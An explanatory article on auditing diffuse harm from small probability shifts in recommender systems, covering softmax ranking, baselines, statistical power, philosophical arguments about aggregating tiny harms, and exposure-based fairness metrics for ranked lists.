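# Auditing diffuse harm from small probability shifts in AI rankings and recommendations

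## How a recommender's probabilities become outcomes

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of items, the few that a person sees. Shopping sites, video platforms, social media feeds, job boards and advertising networks all use them. Search engines do a closely related job, and people now ask chatbots for similar recommendations, such as a running shoe or a hotel. These systems mostly make an item slightly more or less likely to appear, millions of times a day. Any resulting harm may be diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people or occasions that each loss is too small or too uncertain to notice alone. An audit is a systematic check on what a system does, often by outsiders who cannot see inside it.

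An item's *recommendation probability* is the chance that a system shows or names it in response to a given request. A *probability shift* is the difference between that chance and the item's chance under a stated *baseline*, the alternative system or condition used for comparison.

### Candidates, scores and ranking

Large platforms can't evaluate every item for every visitor, so they choose recommendations in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a teaching page for developers, describes a common design in which candidate generation cuts a huge collection down to a small subset, scoring assigns each remaining item a number, and re-ranking adjusts the order for factors such as variety and freshness. If candidate generation leaves an item out, its probability of being recommended is zero, however well it would have scored.

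X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, which makes its feed a convenient example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post's path through the 2025 release. When a user opens the main timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. It removes posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. A machine-learning model then predicts the probability of each of 15 reactions, such as a like, reply or repost, to each remaining post. A weighted sum of these probabilities becomes the post's score, which the software then adjusts with multipliers. At the code's default values, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. The software then filters the posts again and mixes the ranked posts with advertisements.

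The company chooses the weights in that sum. The 2025 release omits their working values, but the 2023 release included some, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With these weights, a post with hypothetical predictions of 1% for a reply, 2% for a repost and 10% for a like would score 0.135 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.205. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights were unchanged, the same post would score 0.12, while a post unlikely to get any replies would score about the same as before. Changing one weight therefore alters the standing of every post on the platform, by amounts that differ from post to post.

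The predictions are rough. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The essay attributes this to the difficulty of predicting individual behavior, though the algorithms are accurate in the aggregate. So a tiny difference between two scores may mean almost nothing for a particular viewer and still redirect a lot of traffic.

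This staged design is about a decade old, and it is changing. *TGR* (2026), an engineering paper on industrial recommenders, lists newer systems in which a generative model replaces one stage or the whole pipeline. Under any of these designs, the system takes requests and returns items, so an auditor can count how often it returns each item.

### Fixed rankings and random draws

A deterministic ranker sorts items by score and shows the top of the list, so the same scores always give the same order. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (Ganguly, 2026) describes a randomised (or stochastic) ranker as a model that produces scores, combined with a sampling method that turns the scores into a probability distribution over all possible rankings. The system then draws one ranking from that distribution.

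The most widely used sampling method is the Plackett–Luce model. It fills the list from the top by drawing items one at a time, without putting them back. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, give the probability for each draw, which follows the *softmax* formula. For item i with score sᵢ among n items still available,

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

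Here exp(s) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Designers can also divide every score by a number called the temperature before applying the formula. *Towards Group-aware Search Success* (2024) tried temperatures from 1/8 to 8. At 8, every item was almost equally likely to be drawn. Lowering the temperature brings the results closer to the fixed ranking.

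One reason companies randomise is fairness to the items. In Ganguly's example, a fixed list for the search "successful CEOs" can show the same demographic group at the top every time, although other people would be just as relevant. Another reason is learning, since a company can't tell whether people like a new item if its system never shows it. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a production video recommender that set aside 1% of its traffic for this exploration, and later 2%, which reduced satisfied engagement by 0.16% and 0.19%. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026), engineers launched a system for choosing thumbnails and set a target of 10% for the chance that a new image beats the established ones and is recommended. *Ranking metrics on non-shuffled traffic* (2019) reports that the advertising company Criteo routinely draws the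 products in its banners at random, though with chances proportional to the raw score instead of its exponential. X's code has an optional switch that adds random noise to the ranking weights, which Bekavac and Mayer found turned off by default.

Chatbots are randomised systems too. A language model normally draws each next fragment of text from a softmax distribution, so the same question can produce different product names on different tries. Researchers therefore have to repeat a question to estimate how likely each name is. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) put questions asking for a single brand name to 102 models eight times each, and *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) sent each of its basic requests 40 times in fresh sessions.

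Probabilities also describe the outcomes of a deterministic ranker, because its scores for the same item differ between users, and each item comes first for some fraction of them. Oosterhuis and colleagues note that a programmer can produce a Plackett–Luce ranking by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the scores and then sorting. If differences in users' tastes shifted the scores in the same pattern, a deterministic ranker would put each item first as often as a randomised ranker serving identical users. Real tastes will not follow that pattern exactly, but an auditor who counts outcomes over many requests can still treat both kinds of system alike.

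### An invented example: ten items and a hundredth of a point

Consider a hypothetical system that answers 100 million requests a day. For each request, it recommends one of the same ten items, using the softmax formula at temperature 1 to convert their scores into probabilities. The ten scores are equal, so each item has a recommendation probability of 0.10 and receives about 10 million recommendations a day.

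Now someone adds 0.01 to one item's score. Its weight relative to each of the other nine becomes exp(0.01), or about 1.01005, so its probability becomes 1.01005 / (1.01005 + 9), or about 0.1009.

| | Equal scores | After adding 0.01 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured item: probability | 0.1000 | 0.1009 | +0.0009 |
| Favoured item: recommendations a day | 10,000,000 | about 10,090,000 | about +90,000 |
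| Each other item: probability | 0.1000 | 0.0999 | −0.0001 |
| Each other item: recommendations a day | 10,000,000 | about 9,990,000 | about −10,000 |

The number of requests has not changed, so the extra 90,000 recommendations come out of the other nine items' share, about 10,000 from each.

The effect of a nudge depends on how the system turns scores into recommendations. With the temperature at 1/8, the same 0.01 would move about 743,000 recommendations a day, and at 8 only about 11,000. A deterministic ranker with identical users would give the favoured item all 100 million. This is a good reason to state findings as shifts in probability rather than changes in score, because score changes aren't comparable across platforms.

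### Compared with what?

The shift of 0.0009 is measured from a baseline of equal scores. A different baseline could change its size or even its sign. Suppose the favoured item's provider posts more often than the others, so that a newest-first feed would show the item in 12% of requests. Compared with that feed, the same system, with the bonus in place, lowers the item's probability by about 0.019. Both figures are correct, but neither means much without its baseline. The philosophical essay *Lecture II* (2024) makes this criticism of the popular phrase "algorithmic amplification", which presupposes a baseline that its users seldom specify.

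Studies of social media usually use the newest-first feed as the baseline. Twitter kept a randomly chosen control group, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on such a feed, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the personalised feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) had each test account browse X's ranked and newest-first feeds, and compared how often a type of content appeared in each. This design avoids differences between accounts, but what an account does in one feed can change what X shows it in the other.

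A newest-first feed is easy to understand as a baseline, but it is hardly neutral, since it gives the most exposure to whoever posts most. Choosing a baseline to suit a given question is difficult, and is largely a problem of attribution.

### How a shift differs from a decision

A bank's refusal of a loan involves one applicant, one lender and one date. The applicant knows about the refusal, can ask for the reasons, and can describe the harm it caused. The question of whether the bank would have lent the money if some fact had been different concerns a single file.

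The invented example has no such file. Of the favoured item's 10.09 million daily recommendations, about one in 112 would not have happened under equal scores, and nothing marks that one out from the other 111. On the users' side, the bonus changes the outcome of roughly one request in 1,100, so someone who makes ten requests a day meets an altered recommendation about once in 111 days and has no way of telling which it was. The provider of one of the other nine items sees 9.99 million recommendations where there would have been 10 million, a drop of a tenth of one percent. (The line is not perfectly sharp. A bank with a cut-off score also turns small changes in scoring into changes in who gets a loan, but each refusal still leaves a letter.)

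### Who can lose, and what an audit has to establish

A shift can harm the user who receives the recommendation, an item's provider, or a third party who is neither. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) divides these groups more finely. Its examples of third parties include songwriters, who earn royalties when a streaming service recommends someone else's recording of their song, and children, who end up with the books a system suggested to their teacher.

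In the invented example, the nine providers certainly lose recommendations. The size of the harm is less certain, because people who are shown an item don't always buy it. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fair ranking* that researchers often treat exposure, the attention an item can expect from its place in a list, as the provider's actual benefit.

If the ten items with equal scores really are equally good, swapping one for another makes users no worse off on average. Users lose if the favoured item is worse, but they can also be harmed when every recommendation is harmless. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender that never shows anything harmful. Its users either click on a recommendation or choose for themselves from a wider stock that includes harmful items. The chance of harm is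 then the chance that a user rejects the recommendations, multiplied by the harmful items' share of the user's preferences. With made-up figures of 40% and 5%, that comes to 2%. If a shift makes the recommendations slightly duller and rejections rise to 41%, harm rises to 2.05%, but an auditor who searched the recommendations for harmful items would find none.

An audit of such a system has to detect, measure and attribute. Detecting means establishing that the favoured item's probability differs from 0.10. Measuring means estimating the size of the difference and how much each party loses from it. Attributing means tracing the shift to a cause and estimating how much of the loss would not have occurred without it. An audit can succeed at one task and still fail at the next. Causes can be hard to trace even when the code is public, as with X's paid blue checkmark. In the 2023 releases, Bekavac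 and Mayer found an explicit rule that multiplied the scores of paying accounts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 that rule was either gone or in code that no longer ran. The checkmark had become an input to the ranking model, where it could raise or lower scores, and the release does not disclose its effect.

Analysts detect and measure shifts using samples, so they rely on three statistical ideas. A difference is *statistically significant* if, with no real shift, chance would produce a difference at least that large less often than a preset rate, usually 5%. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists.

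Suppose an outsider sends the invented system 1,000 requests and gets the favoured item 101 times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.2% to 12.0%. It contains both the true value of 10.09% and 10%, so the result is not significant, and a test of this size would rarely detect such a small shift. Using a full day's log of 100 million requests, the company would get an interval from about 10.084% to 10.096%.

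## What makes a harm diffuse

In the invented system, a bonus of a hundredth of a point changes about 90,000 of the 100 million recommendations made each day. Suppose the favoured item is slightly worse than the other nine, and each swap costs the user two cents on average. Users then lose a total of $1,800 a day, or $657,000 a year. If each user makes ten requests a day, there are 10 million users, and each loses between six and seven cents a year, which none of them would notice or be able to prove.

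A shift does *diffuse* harm when it leaves a group of people worse off in total than they would be under the stated baseline, and the loss is spread over so many people or occasions that each part is too small or too uncertain to notice alone. A loss of seven cents a year, for example, is too small to notice. A loss is too uncertain when the stakes are high, as with a job, but the shift changes the odds so little that nobody can tell whether a particular person would otherwise have got the job. "Diffuse" describes how a harm is distributed, not how severe it is, so a diffuse harm can include some ruined careers if nobody can tell which ones the shift ruined.

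### Disasters, noise and hidden victims

A chatbot that gives one user in ten million lethal medical advice does rare but severe harm. That harm is not diffuse, because each case has a victim and a conversation to investigate. Some cases are borderline. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) mentions a dose of radiation that becomes the unknown cause of a cancer many years later. The patient notices the cancer, but if thousands of people received the same dose and a few more of them than usual fell ill, nobody could tell which cancers the dose had caused, and the harm would be diffuse.

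Random error has no direction, so it mostly cancels. In the invented system, chance typically moves an item's daily count by about 3,000 either way. This random variation grows with the square root of the number of days, so over a year it amounts to about 57,000 recommendations out of 3.65 billion. The bonus for a rival item takes away 10,000 recommendations every day, and because that loss is consistent, it grows in proportion to the number of days and reaches 3.65 million over the year.

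An average can also hide concentrated harm. If an item's chance of appearing drops from 10% to zero for one user in a hundred and stays at 10% for everyone else, the average falls by 0.1 percentage points, the same as if every user's chance had fallen by 0.1 points.

### Small risks, many people

A small risk that many people run can produce more cases than a large risk that few people run. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) illustrated this point in epidemiology with figures on Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and so 51% of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had at least 18 times that risk, but they had only 1% of all births and 13% of the affected babies.

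Rose called this the prevention paradox: a measure that does a population a lot of good may offer little to each person who takes part. Diffuse harm works the same way in reverse, because a small harm to each person can add up to a large harm across the population. More recent evidence fits the pattern for some diseases. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found over 29 years of follow-up that most cases of dementia arise among people at normal risk. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that many cases of some diseases arise within a high-risk group, and that it can then be more efficient to concentrate on that group. Whether most of a recommender's harm is diffuse or concentrated also has to be determined case by case.

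Rose also pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking would not differ between the two groups. Similarly, an auditor who compares users with one another will not detect a shift that reaches every user equally. The auditor needs a baseline without the shift, such as another system or the same system before the change.

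Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, cites a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers. The figures show that a cause can predict individual cases badly and still be responsible for most of them. Because smoking is a large risk, this example doesn't show small risks adding up.

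### The multiplication argument

Anyone who calls a small shift harmful because it happens millions of times relies on five premises:

1. The shift is real.
2. It has a consistent direction.
3. Each affected outcome carries a loss.
4. The losses can be summed.
5. Nothing offsets them.

If all five hold, the harm is the number of requests times the shift times the average loss per swap. In the example that is 100,000,000 × 0.0009 × $0.02, or $1,800 a day. People who make the argument tend to focus on the number of requests, but the result is reliable only if the figures for the shift and the average loss are too.

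An apparent shift may reflect sampling error or the choice of baseline. Multiplying the shift by the number of recommendations also multiplies any error in the estimate. With a sample of a few thousand requests, an auditor can easily overestimate a shift by 0.001, which at 100 million recommendations a day inflates the estimated effect by 100,000 recommendations a day. The favoured item's shift has the opposite sign when measured against a newest-first baseline, so the argument has to use the same baseline throughout.

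Most systems do not guarantee that small shifts will keep favouring the same items. Companies change their ranking weights, as X did in August 2026, and a post or product that gains from one release may lose from the next. A change can also help an item with some users and hurt it with others. But a fixed ranking repeats the same small advantage each time it is used. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) warns that harms from search may accumulate in this way, because users favour higher-ranked results and so turn minor differences in relevance into large gaps in attention. The study held three workshops in which 21 participants examined search results. It collected the kinds of harm that users perceive and did not measure total harm.

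### Does one lost recommendation matter?

Most lost recommendations cost a provider nothing, because most people who see an item don't buy it. The loss can still be estimated as an average. If one recommendation in a hundred leads to a sale, a provider who loses 10,000 recommendations a day loses about 100 sales. Harms that depend on a threshold, such as a shop closing, are harder to account for. A shop doesn't close over one lost sale, nor, it seems, over one more after that. If no single sale determines whether the shop stays open, it is unclear how losing any one of them does harm.

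Parfit's best-known case has this structure. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers, and thinks each acts just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days.

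Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Perhaps pain can increase by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer adds a thousand tiny increments of pain that total a large amount of suffering. Or, if imperceptible pain makes no sense, each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. Parfit believed in imperceptible harms, but preferred to rely on the group explanation because it was less controversial.

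Even readers who share Parfit's conclusion have found his reasoning weak. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but calls his three main arguments highly questionable. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the group that does the harm. Parfit had already withdrawn the appeal to groups in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine".

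The multiplication argument is easier to defend for a recommender than for the Harmless Torturers. One company sets the bonus, so there is no puzzle about who belongs to the group. The bonus also changes 90,000 of the 100 million recommendations outright and leaves the rest alone, so each user runs a small chance of a complete swap rather than getting an imperceptibly worse recommendation. Parfit thought it plausible to say that an imperceptible benefit is not a benefit, but not that a very small chance is not a chance. In his example, a voter has one chance in a hundred million of deciding a US presidential election that affects 200 million Americans. The vote is worth casting if the better candidate would bring each of them, on average, a benefit more than half as great as the burden of voting.

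Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) applies the same reasoning to thresholds. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. A shopper has one chance in 25 of triggering an order, and an order means 25 more chickens raised in misery. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as it sold. (Strictly, a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy a chicken, no purchase makes a difference, not even the 50th, because 66 sales would also trigger two orders.) In the same way, each lost sale has a small chance of being among those that close a shop, and carries a correspondingly small share of the expected loss.

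Kagan goes further and denies that steps that are each imperceptible can ever add up to a perceptible change. A torturer's victim who is asked "Are you in pain?" will say no when every switch is off and yes when a thousand are on. If no single switch changed the answer, it would still be no at the end, so at least one switch must change it. The change could be slight. Kagan suggests that the victim might report mild discomfort 11 times in a hundred instead of 10. That is itself a probability shift, and nobody would detect it by comparing a few reports.

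Julia Nefsky, in a 2011 reply, disputes that there is always a trigger. One of her examples is overfishing, where no precise number of fish marks the point at which a population loses its healthy ability to replenish itself. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the position: in some cases one act has no chance of making a difference, and in others the chance is so small that for all practical purposes the act makes none. Richard Chappell answered the overfishing example in a blog post, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He argues that "healthy" is a vague word for a precise condition that changes by degrees, so each fish taken can make things slightly worse even though there is no exact point at which the population stops being "healthy".

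Chappell's *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) argues that five errors lie behind the idea that many contributions can together cause harm although no single one makes a difference. People round a tiny chance down to zero. They say that a system responds only to large changes, although enough small changes make a large one. They infer from the first increment, which may well be harmless, that all later ones are harmless too. They mistake vague words for vague facts. They also conclude that a threshold can't exist if it depends on luck and circumstance, although these only make it unpredictable. A platform that dismisses a 0.1% loss because no business ever failed over so little makes at least one of these mistakes.

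The dispute continues, but it has moved in Kagan's direction on the question of thresholds. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, finds that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing his conclusion to be wrong, and argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case. In her later paper *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) maintains that an act can help to bring about a result without being what makes the difference. She also uses a distinction of Kagan's that is useful for audits, between the underlying quantity that people's acts change, such as greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and the outcome that matters morally, such as the harm from climate change. Counts of recommendations are an underlying quantity, so an auditor who has measured them has not yet measured the harm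 to anyone.

A more practical worry is that supply chains have buffers. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) rejects the appeal to expected consequences. Chappell's post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes the reason Nefsky takes from Budolfson, which is that someone who knows how much slack a supply chain has may be confident that one purchase is nowhere near a threshold. In that case, the average effect is the wrong figure to use. Kagan grants this for a shopper who knows that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day.

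Unlike a shopper, a large platform shifts recommendations among thousands of providers every day. Some of them are close to a threshold and most are not, so the average effect is a fair guide to what the platform does. Budolfson's objection would have more force if there were only nine providers, all comfortably profitable. They would lose income, but multiplying that loss would not show that any of them was likely to close.

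### Adding up cents

Even if every loss is real, adding them together may be a mistake. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man pinned under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint comparable to the trapped man's. Larry Temkin similarly argues in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that no number of people each getting one more lick of a lollipop could outweigh one person's death. On views like these, many people losing seven cents each, for a total of $657,000, is not morally equivalent to one person losing $657,000.

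It is hard to say which harms such a view should treat as relevant to each other. Scanlon allows that a less serious harm can still be relevant to a more serious one, so many broken legs can count against a death even if lollipops don't. But if harms count against each other only within the same category of seriousness, the mildest and gravest harms in a category will be relevant to each other, as *On the Concept of a Morally Relevant Harm* notes, while two nearly equal harms on either side of a boundary will not.

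The objection does not apply to every sum. In another of Parfit's cases, the Drops of Water, a thousand people each pour a pint into a cart that supplies a thousand men suffering from thirst, so each donor gives each man a thousandth of a pint. These benefits all reach the same men, so the total is what each man drinks. A provider who loses 10,000 recommendations every day is in the same situation, since one business bears the whole loss.

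The comparison with lollipops also doesn't apply to uncertain losses. If a shift slightly lowers a million people's chances of hearing about a job, some of them will miss out on a job because of it. Philosophers may argue about whether to weigh each person's small risk or the lost job, but the job is not trivial. The case against summing is therefore strongest where each person's loss is still tiny once the outcomes are known, as with the users' seven cents. In such cases, an auditor should report the number of people and the typical loss alongside the total, so that readers who reject the sum can still use the findings.

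### Gains on the other side

Something usually offsets the losses, because a recommendation that one item loses goes to another. Suppose each recommendation is worth five cents to a provider, and nine providers each lose 10,000 a day to a tenth. Each of the nine loses $500 a day and the tenth gains $4,500, so the providers as a group lose nothing. Counting only the losses would misreport this transfer as a harm of $4,500 a day.

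Weighing the harms against the benefits is also hard, because it requires measuring small effects on both sides. Rose cites a trial in which clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. He warns that risks this low can determine whether a mass programme does more good than harm, yet may be impossible to detect.

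A subtler objection is that the loss would have happened anyway. Venkatesh argues in *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* (2023) that an act can make no difference, however large its effects, because a similar act would have replaced it. Suppose the platform withdrew the bonus and the favoured provider bought advertising instead. The other nine might lose just as many recommendations, so the bonus would do no harm compared with that alternative. That seems too generous to the platform. In Parfit's simplest example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Auditors can at least state which replacement their baseline assumes, though dividing up responsibility is a harder problem that belongs to attribution.

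### Three test cases

Suppose one of the ten items is a job vacancy that a million users would all like to know about. Each user makes 50 requests, and each request independently has the usual 10% chance of showing the vacancy. We can compare lowering that chance slightly for every user with reducing it to zero for a few.

| | Everyone drops from 10% to 9.9% | One person in 1,000 drops from 10% to zero | One person in 100 drops from 10% to zero |
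|---|---|---|---|
| Showings lost | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Extra people who never see the vacancy | about 290 | about 1,000 | about 9,950 |

It is tempting to think that everyone's losing 0.1 percentage points amounts to the same as one person in a thousand losing the whole chance. That would be so if the chance had been a certainty. When it is only 10%, one person in a hundred has to lose it entirely before the number of lost showings is equal. Even then the effects on people are very different. Someone who loses 0.1 points will almost always see the vacancy on another request, and someone with no chance never will. The small loss for everyone is a diffuse harm, and the exclusions are concentrated harms. (If each person made only one request, about 1,000 fewer people would see the vacancy either way, and the difference would lie in who had run the risk.)

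Now suppose the system raises the chance to 12% for men and lowers it to 8% for women, with half a million of each. The average is still 10%, so an audit of only the item's overall probability would find no shift. But a woman now sees the vacancy an average of four times in 50 requests instead of five. About 5,200 more women and 1,700 fewer men never see it, so about 3,400 more people miss the vacancy even though the expected total number of showings is unchanged. The harm to women is diffuse because hardly any individual could tell that her odds had changed. The shift also consistently disadvantages the same people, as the multiplication argument requires. If the system instead chose 12% or 8% at random for each request, each user's chance would be 10% and there would be no harm of this kind.

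Finally, suppose that the favoured item is better than the other nine and each swap saves the user two cents. The users gain $1,800 a day, less than a fiftieth of a cent each, and the nine other providers still each lose $500 a day. Although only nine providers are harmed, each one's loss consists of 10,000 five-cent losses a day, spread among ten million recommendations, and ordinary changes in traffic would easily hide it. The shift therefore meets the definition of diffuse harm to the nine, while it benefits the users and the tenth provider.

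That doesn't make it wrong. Businesses often lose customers to better rivals, and if the bonus only corrects a system that had undervalued the better item, the nine have little to complain about. They would have a better complaint if the platform had added the bonus to earn a higher commission. For anyone who accepts Scanlon's argument, the users' gain doesn't settle whether the bonus is wrong, because each user gains only a trivial amount while the nine have substantial losses.

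## Measuring the exposure a ranking gives

The invented system recommends one item per request, so counting recommendations shows what each provider gets. Most online shops, search engines and job sites show a list instead. People read lists from the top and many stop early, so the tenth item gets far less attention than the first, though the system recommended both. An audit of a list therefore has to measure exposure, the attention each item is likely to get.

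### Position weights

To calculate exposure, researchers give each position a weight, which stands for the fraction of users who look at it. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, multiply each weight by the probability that the item lands in that position, and add up the results:

exposure of item i = Pᵢ₁v₁ + Pᵢ₂v₂ + … + Pᵢₙvₙ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the system puts item i in position j, and vⱼ is the weight of position j. If the system shows only one item, v₁ is 1, every other weight is zero, and an item's exposure equals its probability of being recommended.

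Many studies use the logarithmic discount, vⱼ = 1/log₂(1 + j), which gives the first six positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. This formula is a convention borrowed from a measure of search quality and doesn't describe any particular reader. The weights fall slowly, so position 1,023 still has a tenth of the weight of position 1.

The main alternative comes from rank-biased precision, another measure of search quality, and is based on a model of how a reader moves down the list. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) describe a reader who looks at the first item and, after each item, goes on to the next with probability γ, the reader's "patience". The chance of reaching position j is therefore vⱼ = γʲ⁻¹. With a patience of 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, and the reader looks at five items on average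 if the list is long. Diaz and colleagues also use a model in which a relevant item may satisfy the reader, who then stops, so an item's exposure depends on what ranks above it as well as on its position.

### Six job candidates

Singh and Joachims use a small example to show how much position matters. A job site ranks six candidates for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and the three women 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76, where 0.78 means that 78% of the employers making this search would find the candidate relevant. Sorting by relevance, which is the most useful order for employers, puts the men in the first three positions. With the logarithmic discount, the average exposures are:

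- men: (1 + 0.63 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.71
- women: (0.43 + 0.39 + 0.36) / 3 = 0.39

The groups' average relevance differs by 0.03, or about 4%, and the women get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims's introduction puts the gap at 30%. That is close to the difference between the groups' shares of total exposure, which are 64% and 36%.)

The 45% figure depends on the choice of weights. Under rank-biased precision, the women's average exposure is γ³ times the men's, because each woman ranks three places below a man. At a patience (γ) of 0.9, the women get 73% as much exposure as the men. At 0.8 they get 51%, and at 0.5 they get 12.5%.

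Equalising the two groups' exposure makes the ranking only slightly less useful to employers in this case. Singh and Joachims calculated the most useful ranking that does so, a random mixture of two fixed orders. It lowered a standard score for the ranking's usefulness from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. But a rule of equal exposure takes no account of relevance. If the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would lead to the same mixture, and roughly every second candidate on the list would interest almost no employer.

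### Near-ties

Sorting discards the margins between scores. If the job site raised the top woman's score by 0.009, she would stay in fourth place with the same exposure. If it raised her score by 0.011, she would pass the third man, and her exposure would jump from 0.43 to 0.50, a rise of 16%. Adding 0.06 to all three women's scores would put them above all the men and swap the men's and women's average exposure. A fixed ranking can therefore hide a shift in scores or magnify it many times, depending on how close the competing scores are. An auditor who sees only the order can't infer the size of a score shift from the size of a jump in exposure, or conclude from a stable order that the scores haven't changed.

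Randomised ranking removes the jump, because the chance of each order changes smoothly with the scores. If the site drew its list from the Plackett–Luce model at temperature 1, using the relevance figures as scores, the small gap in relevance would produce a small gap in exposure, with the men averaging about 0.553 and the women about 0.549.

The same thing happens in the invented example if the system shows all ten items as a list. With equal scores and logarithmic weights, each item has an exposure of 0.4544, the average of the ten weights. In a randomised list, the bonus of 0.01 raises the favoured item's exposure to 0.4555, a gain of a quarter of one percent, and lowers each of the others to 0.4542. With the same bonus, a deterministic ranker that broke ties at random would put the favoured item first every time, giving it an exposure of 1 and the others an average of 0.39.

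### From exposures to a score

Researchers have proposed many ways to condense a table of exposures into one number. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, wrote out the main ones in a common notation and found that most of them use weighted exposure. These metrics differ mainly in what they compare it with and in how they combine different rankings.

**Group exposure ratios.** The simplest score divides one group's average exposure by another's. For the six candidates, the ratio of women's exposure to men's is 0.39/0.71, or 0.55. This resembles the impact ratio in US employment guidelines, which has a threshold of four-fifths, but it compares attention instead of selections. Where the groups differ in relevance, Singh and Joachims first divide each group's exposure by its average relevance. The ratio of men to women is then (0.71/0.80) / (0.39/0.77), or about 1.75,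 so the men get about 75% more exposure per unit of relevance. Another version uses expected clicks, which they model as exposure times relevance.

**Equity of attention.** No fixed list can give ten equally good items equal exposure, since only one of them can come first. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore judge a whole series of rankings. They want each item's accumulated attention to be proportional to its accumulated relevance. After scaling both so that they add up to one in each ranking, they measure unfairness as

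|A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + … + |Aₙ − Rₙ|

where Aᵢ is the attention item i has received so far and Rᵢ is its relevance so far. An item that does badly in one ranking can catch up in a later one. Biega and colleagues tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, repeating one ranking 20,000 times for each city. Unfairness rose in a straight line. When they let a program reorder the listings to make up each one's shortfall, with no limit on the loss of ranking quality, unfairness showed no significant growth.

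**Attention-weighted rank fairness** is Raj and Ekstrand's name for a measure by Sapiezynski and colleagues. It compares each group's share of all exposure with a target, such as the group's share of the population. The women in the job example fill half the places and get 36% of the exposure, a shortfall of 14 percentage points. An auditor can report that figure or put the shares into a distance formula. In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They subtract it from 1 so that a perfectly fair ranking scores 1. The ranking of the six candidates scores 0.989, although no other order would give the women less exposure. Putting all the women first also scores 0.989, because the formula ignores which group is ahead.

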